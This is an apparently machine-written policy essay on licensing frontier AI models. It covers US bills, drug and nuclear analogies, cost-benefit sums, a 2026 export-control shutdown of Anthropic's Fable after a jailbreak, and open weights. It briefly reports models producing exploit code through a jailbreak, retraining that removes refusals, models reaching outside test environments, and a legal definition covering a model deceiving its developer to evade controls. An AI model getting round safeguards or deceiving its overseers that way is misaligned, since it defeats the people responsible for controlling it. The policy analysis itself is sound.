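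A general licence might suit the hiring tool better. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses general licences for some low-risk devices that contain radioactive material, including certain exit signs. Owners don't have to apply, but they must follow the published conditions. Employers could likewise use a hiring tool without applying, as long as they had a current bias audit, told job applicants about the tool and kept records.

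### From application to decision

Suppose the developer of the general-purpose model wants to release it in September and applies for a licence in May. The application includes a safety case, test results, evidence about the security of the weights, and a plan for who will get access and when. The authority checks that the application is complete. Reviewers then compare the developer's claims with the auditor's findings, run some tests of their own and send questions. Smith would have developers test models at regular intervals during training as well as before release, which would give reviewers a record of how the model's abilities developed.

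The authority can approve the release, approve it with conditions, refuse it, or ask for more evidence. It should give written reasons so the developer can tell what to fix or what to appeal against.

A licensing law also has to settle what happens if the authority misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release. CAISI can't block a release, and the developer can go ahead if CAISI doesn't finish in time. The institute points out that the requirement is therefore only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If CAISI could evaluate four models a quarter and developers submitted ten, six would be released without a finished evaluation, probably including the hardest ones to evaluate.

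American drug law once had a similar default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug stayed off the American market only because she repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company gave up in 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress then changed the law so that no new drug could go on sale without the FDA's approval.

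### Conditions

The table shows conditions that an authority might attach for the two invented systems.

| Condition | General-purpose model | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | 1,000 vetted users for a month, then 100,000, then everyone | Recruiters keep reading every application until the tool has scored 2,000 |
| Verified users | Customers prove their identity and workplace before getting help with advanced biology | The vendor sells only to employers it has identified |
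| Barred uses | Controlling laboratory equipment | Judging emotions; deciding whom to dismiss |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours if someone steals the weights or defeats the weapons filter | Within 15 days if any group's impact ratio falls below 0.8 |
| Expiry | After 12 months | After 12 months, with a new audit before renewal |

Staged release limits the damage from faults the tests missed, but the early stages have to be big enough to reveal them. Suppose one user in 20,000 finds a way past the model's filters each month. The chance that anyone finds one in the first month is only 5% with 1,000 users, but over 99% with 100,000. Vetted users are also less likely than the public to look for a way past the filters, so the authority should pay some of them to attack the model.

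Checking users' identities lets a developer give real scientists answers that it refuses to everyone else. This would do little to stop a scientist with bad intentions or a criminal with a stolen account.

A ban on particular uses is hard to enforce unless someone can see how people use the system. Smith suggests that licences should require developers to monitor a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous behaviour. For the general-purpose model, this would mean software scanning millions of private conversations, so the licence should also limit who can read them and how long the developer can keep them.

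Incident reporting depends on a clear definition of an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that, four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act is fairly specific. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of the weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Such deception counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. People could still argue for years about what "materially" means.

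When a 12-month licence expires, the developer has to show that the system is still safe enough, using a year of evidence about how people used it. If the licence were permanent, the authority would have to show that something was wrong before withdrawing it.

### Changes, suspension and appeal

A licence for one version of a model is of limited use if the developer can change the model freely. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in deployment that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as releasing the model's weights or adding a feature. This definition is nearly circular, because a developer has to know whether a change needs an assessment to know whether it is substantial. The bill would give the responsible Commerce Department official 180 days to write clearer criteria. Good criteria would refer to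 things a developer can check, such as whether the model can now run code or operate equipment.

Suspension should usually be narrower than a complete shutdown, because withdrawing a popular model overnight harms many people who did nothing wrong, including companies that built products such as hiring tools on it. If a licensed model turned out to give good instructions for growing a pathogen, the authority could order the developer to switch off its biology features or return to an earlier version. The licence could require the developer to keep an older approved version ready for this purpose.

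When a developer appeals a suspension, it is hard to decide whether the model should stay off the market until the court rules. If the case takes six months and competitors overtake the model in nine, a developer that wins will still have lost most of the model's commercial life. But lifting the suspension during the appeal would expose the public to the risk for those six months. A short deadline for the first court ruling would reduce both harms.

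### Who can stop a release

The American proposals differ over who can stop a release and what they have to show.

| Proposal | Who can stop a release | On what showing | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer has to win approval | No release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The Secretary of Commerce | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Release, if the model meets federal standards |
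| ControlAI's plan | An independent commission | The developer has to show that it meets safety requirements | No training or release |
| Framework discussed by the Institute for Security and Technology | Not the evaluator | None | Release after the deadline |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court | The Commerce Department has to make a detailed case that the model poses a risk | Release |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that independent verifiers would do the testing and that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

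The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. They consider the Act the strongest of the bills.

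The SAFE AI Act covers more than the MONITOR Act, but the MONITOR Act's rule is more cautious when officials are understaffed or undecided, because the model stays unreleased. Another problem with the SAFE AI Act is that, although the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, enough time for a developer that released a model every three months to release six. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the emergency power as a targeted one, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

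An earlier bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would have put the Department of Energy in charge of evaluating advanced AI systems. *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (Nextgov, 2025) reports that developers could not have sold such a system across state lines until it met the bill's safety criteria. But in the bill itself, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the stated purpose of the testing programme is to give Congress data for overseeing AI, which sounds more like research than licensing.

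Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes talks in September 2026 among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on a draft that would also have let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A developer could have challenged the decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed how much power the government should have.

Anthropic's draft bill, which it circulated in Congress in October, would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer,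 its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

There is a case for involving a judge, because a government that can block models can use this power against a company it dislikes. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of being targeted by a "capricious executive branch". But a judge could provide much of the same protection by reviewing an order within days after the government issues it. If the government has to ask the court first, the model stays available while government lawyers prove a danger they may have discovered only that week. Calvin's objection also seems right. A court that has to weigh only one side's losses will tend to favour that side.

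Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording that overrides state laws.

### Stopping a model after release

If the government can act only after release, the developer decides whether to release a model in the first place. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Trahan's office (2026) describes the procedure. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days,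 and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

If the Secretary issued a provisional order against the invented model on 1 March and a final one on 15 April, the final order would lapse on 14 July. The government would then have to act to keep the prohibition in place, whereas under a licence with an expiry date the developer has to act to keep its permission. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted.

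The penalty for disobeying an order from the Secretary is up to $10 million per violation per day. Over 45 days, that could reach $450 million, half of what the hypothetical developer earned in three years. But the Secretary could issue an order against the model only after the extra reinforcement learning took it past 10²⁶ FLOP.

The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may be easier to meet than it sounds. The July text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. On a literal reading, a model that could help with an attack some day already poses a "present" risk, even if nobody is planning one. A court might well reject that reading because it would leave the word "imminent" with no effect.

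Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still includes a power to block dangerous models and that, unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws.

The EU has a similar power over models on its market. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding. A developer that ignores a request can face the same maximum fine as a company that breaks the Act's transparency rules. For the hypothetical developer, that is roughly $17 million, less than two days' worth of the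 maximum American penalty. It might not be enough to make the developer withdraw its main product.

National authorities will have stronger powers over the hiring tool once the high-risk duties apply. If they find that it poses a risk and breaks the Act's rules, they can order its developer to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

An order after release lets officials act on evidence from real use, which is a big advantage over a licence. Developers of harmless models also don't have to wait for approval. But somebody has to notice the danger in time. The July bill would require verifiers to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the very largest developers would have a verifier, and the hypothetical developer isn't one of them.

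### What drugs and reactors show

Advocates of AI licensing often cite medicines and nuclear power, two industries with decades of experience of it.

Drug approval has prevented some disasters, as the thalidomide case shows. It also does harm that is harder to see, because nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a drug. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter law of 1962 had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and done patients more harm than good. Critics replied that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too, so the law can't have caused the whole fall.

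The evidence about speed is better. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund more FDA reviewers, and the agency has worked to deadlines. In a 2008 study, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs approved under the new system led to the loss of about 56,000, even on extreme assumptions. These estimates strongly support giving a licensing authority enough staff.

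In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the finding is a reason not to set short deadlines for regulators that lack the staff to meet them.

Approval also misses harms that trials are too small or too short to reveal. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Millions of people had taken it by 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

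Nuclear licensing gives less clear evidence about safety. No member of the public is known to have died from radiation after an accident at an American commercial reactor, but there are no unlicensed reactors for comparison. A licensed reactor at Three Mile Island partially melted down in March 1979, about three months after it began commercial operation.

Inspection after a licence is granted can also fail. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected cracks in reactors like the one at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and it drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. It then let the owner wait until February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC had signs of a problem and the power to act, but it gave way to the owner because a shutdown was expensive for the company.

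Critics often blame licensing for the cost of nuclear power, with some justification. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia waited almost four years for their licences. But the first of them then took more than eleven years to start commercial operation, so the review accounts for a minority of the delay. (Safety rules can also slow construction, which this comparison doesn't capture.)

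The Shoreham nuclear reactor near New York City is a useful warning for AI licensing because it was built before it was settled whether it could operate. Its owner finished the plant in the 1980s at a cost of about $6 billion, but it never operated commercially, largely because state and local officials would not accept that people could evacuate the area. Under the rules of that time, a company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Since 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also offered a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction and sets the tests that the finished plant must pass.

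AI regulators couldn't copy all of this, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. They could still agree on the tests and pass marks before training starts. Before spending hundreds of millions of dollars, a developer would then know what it had to show, and it would find it harder to argue afterwards for an easier test.

The comparison with drugs and reactors fails in other ways. A drug is a fixed substance tested without an adversary, whereas people search for ways around a model's safeguards. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, but a model can help its user harm strangers. Unlike a reactor, a model can be moved and copied. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor far better than anyone understands how a large model works. These differences make the danger of an unlicensed model harder to contain, but they also make a reviewer's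 approval less reliable.

### When a review is worth its cost

Invented figures can show how the balance works. Suppose that each harmful model would do $50 billion of damage and that a review catches 60% of these models. The review delays every model, at a cost of $0.2 billion each. It also wrongly blocks 5% of safe models, and each of those mistakes costs $2 billion in lost benefits. If *h* is the share of models that are harmful, the average gain per model, in billions of dollars, is:

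(h × 0.6 × 50) − 0.2 − ((1 − h) × 0.05 × 2)

The review costs about $0.3 billion per model. If 2% of models are harmful, it prevents $0.6 billion of damage per model, a net gain of about $0.3 billion. If only 0.5% are harmful, it prevents $0.15 billion, a net loss of about $0.15 billion. The review breaks even when about 1% of models are harmful.

Nobody knows whether the real share of harmful models is 0.5% or 2%, and experience won't settle it soon. By the 3/n rule, about 300 comparable models would have to prove harmless before anyone could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are harmful. The other assumptions matter just as much. The break-even point would rise to about 2% if the review caught only 30% of harmful models, and fall to about 0.1% if a harmful model did $500 billion of damage. This is the main reason to license only the most dangerous class of models. The hiring tool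 can do serious harm, but not on this scale, and an audit costs far less than a delay.

The result also depends on what the government can do after a model is released. Suppose that an emergency order would halve the damage from a harmful model. The licence then prevents only $25 billion of damage for each harmful model it catches, and even if 2% of models are harmful, it barely breaks even. Supporters of licensing therefore have to show both that models are dangerous and that acting after release would be too late. The second point is much easier to show for a stolen model or an engineered virus than for a chatbot that gives bad financial advice.

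The calculation leaves out that developers who expect a review may build safer models, and that reviewers may get a fault fixed without blocking the model. Both would make the licence more valuable. But official approval may also make users and companies less careful. If a rival sells a comparable model, blocking a safe one costs less than $2 billion, and blocking a harmful one prevents less damage. Using an average of $50 billion also counts ten disasters of that size the same as one of $500 billion, although a society can recover from the ten smaller ones much more easily. The calculation also ignores that most of the people who would bear the damage are not those who would lose money from the delay.

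### Small firms, delay and speech

A common objection to licences is that they protect large companies from competition. Smith warns that excessive rules could lock in a few powerful firms. Waiting for a decision is probably a bigger problem for new firms than the application fee. For example, a start-up that spends $60 million a month would spend $240 million during a four-month wait before it could sell anything, while an established rival could keep selling an older model that already has a licence.

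The usual reply is that a high threshold would exempt nearly all small firms, because very few of them train frontier models. This argument is persuasive for a licence that covers only frontier models, but much less so for ControlAI's application licence, which would apply to the thirty-person company behind the hiring tool. An authority could reduce the harm to new companies by waiving their fees, as the FDA can for a small company's first application, and by letting these companies sell to a limited group of vetted customers during the review. It would also have to resist large companies that lobby for requirements only they can afford.

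Another objection is that delaying a licence can lead to deaths. If the invented model's medical advice would save 500 people a year, a four-month wait would lead to about 167 deaths. Those people's safety matters too, so the delay is justified only if the review prevents greater harm and the authority has kept the wait as short as it can. Staged release helps because hospitals could use the model under supervision while reviewers finish testing whether it would help someone make a weapon.

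The free-speech objection has the most legal force in the United States, where courts are very suspicious of any system that requires official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected speech and must, within a short, fixed time, either issue a licence or go to court, where a judge must decide promptly.

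If a court applied these tests to AI, a licence that requires the developer to prove its model safe would fail the first one. Anthropic's draft fits them much better. Whether the tests apply is unsettled, because a model can produce text but can also break into a computer or operate a machine. The best defence of licensing is that the government would be licensing dangerous abilities and not opinions. As with ethical conditions, that defence holds only if the law confines the authority to narrowly defined harms.

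## Release approval in the United States without a licensing law

None of the American licensing proposals is law, but in June 2026 the federal government forced a frontier model off the market three days after its release. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its newest model at officials' request. The government relied on export law, which was not written for chatbots, and on a voluntary testing programme.

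### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In May, while the White House was still settling on a response, President Trump postponed a ceremony for an order on AI oversight because he was concerned that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported.

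On 2 June he signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which officials would help choose. The order does not limit how long those partners can then have the model before its public release.

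The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model can calculate its training compute fairly accurately, but has to ask the government whether the model is covered. The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure.

The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore can't use the order as the legal basis for a licence, but the disclaimer doesn't stop them from using some other power to the same effect.

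### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Because it couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, it switched both models off for everyone.

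The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the technique gave users nothing new. In its own tests, every other model, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

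Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable stayed barred. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

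In return, Anthropic had to make three commitments, listed in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company trained a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security.

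These are much like the conditions on a deployment licence. But Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms are undisclosed, and Lutnick can reimpose the controls if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The commitments have no expiry date.

### How an export control becomes a licence

Export law is already a licensing system, because companies need permission to send controlled items abroad. The government normally publishes a list of what it controls, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately and in confidence, without public consultation. Another rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Together, these powers let the Commerce Department control who may use a product even within the United States, and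 a company that can't tell which users are permitted has to withdraw the product completely.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes the Fable letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He finds the legal authority plausible but doubts that using a model remotely is an "export", because the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

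The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, had an odd legal basis. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce justified restricting every foreign national by citing a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither establishes that typing a question into a chatbot "releases" the technology behind it, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

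Commerce's best argument is probably that access to Fable's answers may amount to access to the technology if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. The essay objects that the rules on foreigners inside the United States exclude software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein also suggests that some outputs are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those outputs, but it is a weak reason to block the whole model unless filters fail to stop them.

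A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on 23 June. The government lifted them a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

### Why OpenAI agreed to wait

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. The company had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it released it only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

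No order obliged OpenAI to wait those twelve days, but the company had just seen the government switch off a competitor's best model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, was asked in Congress how the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order (S&P Global, 2026).

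An example with invented figures shows how strong such a threat can be. Suppose officials ask the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model, which earns $550 million a year, to delay a release for a month. If all its income depended on the release, waiting would cost about $46 million. If the developer refuses, officials might order the model offline for six months, which would cost $275 million. The developer expects to lose less by waiting whenever it thinks the chance of such an order is above about one in six. This holds whether or not the model is dangerous, and even if a court would eventually overturn the order, provided the ruling took six months to arrive.

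OpenAI's agreement doesn't prove coercion, because the company may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as free testing by government experts or concern about its model. But once a government has made one credible threat, its requests alone can achieve much of what a licensing law would.

### Licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them, without clear authority from Congress. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the combination of steps and the secrecy around them.

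The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of policy advocates urged the president on 9 September to release it.

The Center for American Progress gives two examples of how officials could abuse secret rules. They could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Or they could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. The center has no evidence that either has happened, and it plainly dislikes this president, but a system this open to abuse would be bad under any president.

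A developer that hears nothing from officials can release its model at its own risk, so the arrangement is closer to a veto that officials may or may not use than to licensing. This is easier than licensing for companies the government ignores, but it makes planning harder, because a licence applicant at least knows what to submit and when the answer is due. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer, a publication that favours government oversight of dangerous models, calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime.

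### The case for acting quickly

The administration gives a different account. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and by his account they imposed the export control as a last resort after the company refused. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Kessler testified that the decision was based on the government's risk evaluation and that this kind of letter needed no review by other departments.

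There is a good general argument for this. Once a jailbreak works, anyone who learns it can use it within minutes, while writing a public rule takes months. Publishing detailed reasons could also teach attackers the method. And Congress had not given the government a power designed for this purpose, so officials had to use one that fit awkwardly or not act at all. If they sincerely believed that Fable could help someone attack a hospital or a power grid, it was reasonable to take it offline for a few days.

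The argument is weaker on the known facts. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a shutdown, though officials may have had classified evidence to the contrary.

The order also did some damage to security. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, emphasises that the order cut off people who were using Mythos to find and repair flaws. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

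The letter of 30 June contained no criteria for bringing the controls back, even though it followed more than two weeks of talks. Urgency can't explain that omission, though it might excuse the bare letter of 12 June. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but argues that even if it was, the government was apparently caught by surprise and improvised with powers meant for other things, and that the company had no due process.

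### What published rules would have changed

Much of the dispute over Fable was about a fact both sides could have checked. If a published rule had allowed the government to suspend a model only if a jailbreak gave users a dangerous ability that no other public model offered, Commerce could have run the Amazon prompts on GPT-5.5 and had an answer in a day or two. Without a rule, the two sides could agree on what Fable had done and still disagree about whether it mattered. On 1 July, Fortune (2026) quoted Lutnick's explanation that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a claim no test could settle.

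Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. This is a sensible start, but the jailbreak that got Anthropic into trouble would score low on added ability, so somebody other than the companies should set the scale.

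Published rules would also let competitors see whether the government was treating them alike. Rozenshtein wrote in June that officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking ability. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. OpenAI received a request instead of export controls. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This does not prove favouritism. OpenAI may have fared better because it consulted officials before its launch and agreed to wait. But nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right, and that harms trust in the decision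 even if it was fair.

Courts could not easily have helped. The June order creates no enforceable rights, and a company that agrees to a request has no order to appeal. Export law exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the ordinary rules of judicial review, so a challenger must usually show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Customers had even less protection. If the hiring tool's vendor had built its product on Fable, it would have lost the product for 18 days without notice or a hearing. Spencer Fane now advises companies to cover this risk in their contracts, which can move the loss to someone else but can't prevent it.

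### The White House accord

In September the administration asked companies to regulate themselves instead. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached outside their test environments. On 29 September Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. (The White House's later statement lists Musk's company as SpaceX.) Amazon and Microsoft were not among the six companies that signed.

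*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board that oversees everyone else and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

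The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan lists what they agreed on.

| Due | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team; engage an outside auditor; announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls; try to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

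Oddly, the company must have an auditor in place a month before it must have any standards to audit against. The standards are also internal, so the audit may check whether the company follows them but not whether they are adequate. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" meet the deadline for the board review.

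The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Pressure to comply could still come from outside the accord. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a company that wrote the accord's promises into its framework could be fined for breaking them. Officials could also respond to a missed deadline with another export-control letter, although a delay in appointing an auditor would be an even more unusual reason for one than a jailbreak. The accord's main practical effect may be to make a refusal visible, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask each of the six named companies who its auditor is.

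## Open weights, foreign developers and internal use

The White House accord covers only six American companies. A licensing law could cover more developers, but it would be much less effective once a developer published a model's weights. It would also have little effect on a foreign company with no American business, or on a model that a company used only internally.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

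When a developer runs a model on its own servers, an authority can order the developer to add a filter, ban a user or switch the model off, and the change affects everyone at once. If the developer has published the weights, the same order changes only the developer's copy, and everyone who has downloaded the model can keep running it.

Licence conditions on users also stop working, because a user with the weights can leave out the filters that scan requests and train the model a little further so that it stops refusing. Ansari finds that such retraining removes the controls inside a model, although controls outside it, such as those at a cloud provider, can survive. Retraining the hypothetical model on 10 million tokens would take 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is less than a millionth of its original training compute, far below the one-third at which EU rules would give the user a developer's duties.

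Publishing the weights also invalidates the developer's safety case, which assumed that they would stay private. The developer would instead have to argue that the model couldn't help a novice make a pathogen even after an expert had retrained it.

### How far open models trail

Licensing closed models is less useful if an open model with the same abilities soon follows. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. As of December 2026, the best open models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open models will soon match OpenAI's models at finding and exploiting security weaknesses.

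In the earlier cost calculation, a harmful model did $50 billion of damage, and a review broke even if about 1% of models were harmful. Suppose the damage would be spread evenly over two years, and an equally capable open model appears after six months. Blocking the closed model then prevents only $12.5 billion of damage, and the review breaks even only if about 4% of models are harmful. The delay prevents more damage if people use those six months to prepare.

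### Testing, delay and duties on hosts

One remedy is a stricter test before a developer publishes a model's weights. Testers would remove the model's safeguards, retrain it for a dangerous task and measure what it could then do. OpenAI did much of this before it published gpt-oss in 2025, and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach its threshold for high risk. The test needs an especially wide safety margin because nobody can withdraw the model later.

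A developer could also keep a model on its own servers for six months before publishing its weights. It might then learn of dangerous abilities while it could still switch the model off. The delay would help most against hacking, because defenders could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had an unfiltered copy. It would help much less against pathogens, since six months is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

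Legislators could place duties on the services that store and run open models. A hosting site could remove versions without safeguards, and a cloud provider could check its customers' identities. The invented model's weights take up 800 gigabytes uncompressed, so running it in that form would require at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which most people would have to rent. But a distilled model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer.

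Even at cloud providers, use is harder to check than training. Ansari notes that companies training models book large blocks of computing time, whereas people using them send huge numbers of small, often automated requests, and monitoring each one intrudes on privacy. He rates twenty ways of overseeing models in use and finds that commercial technology already exists for fifteen. However, this rating assumes a cooperative provider and users of low to medium skill, and none of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

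### The case for open models

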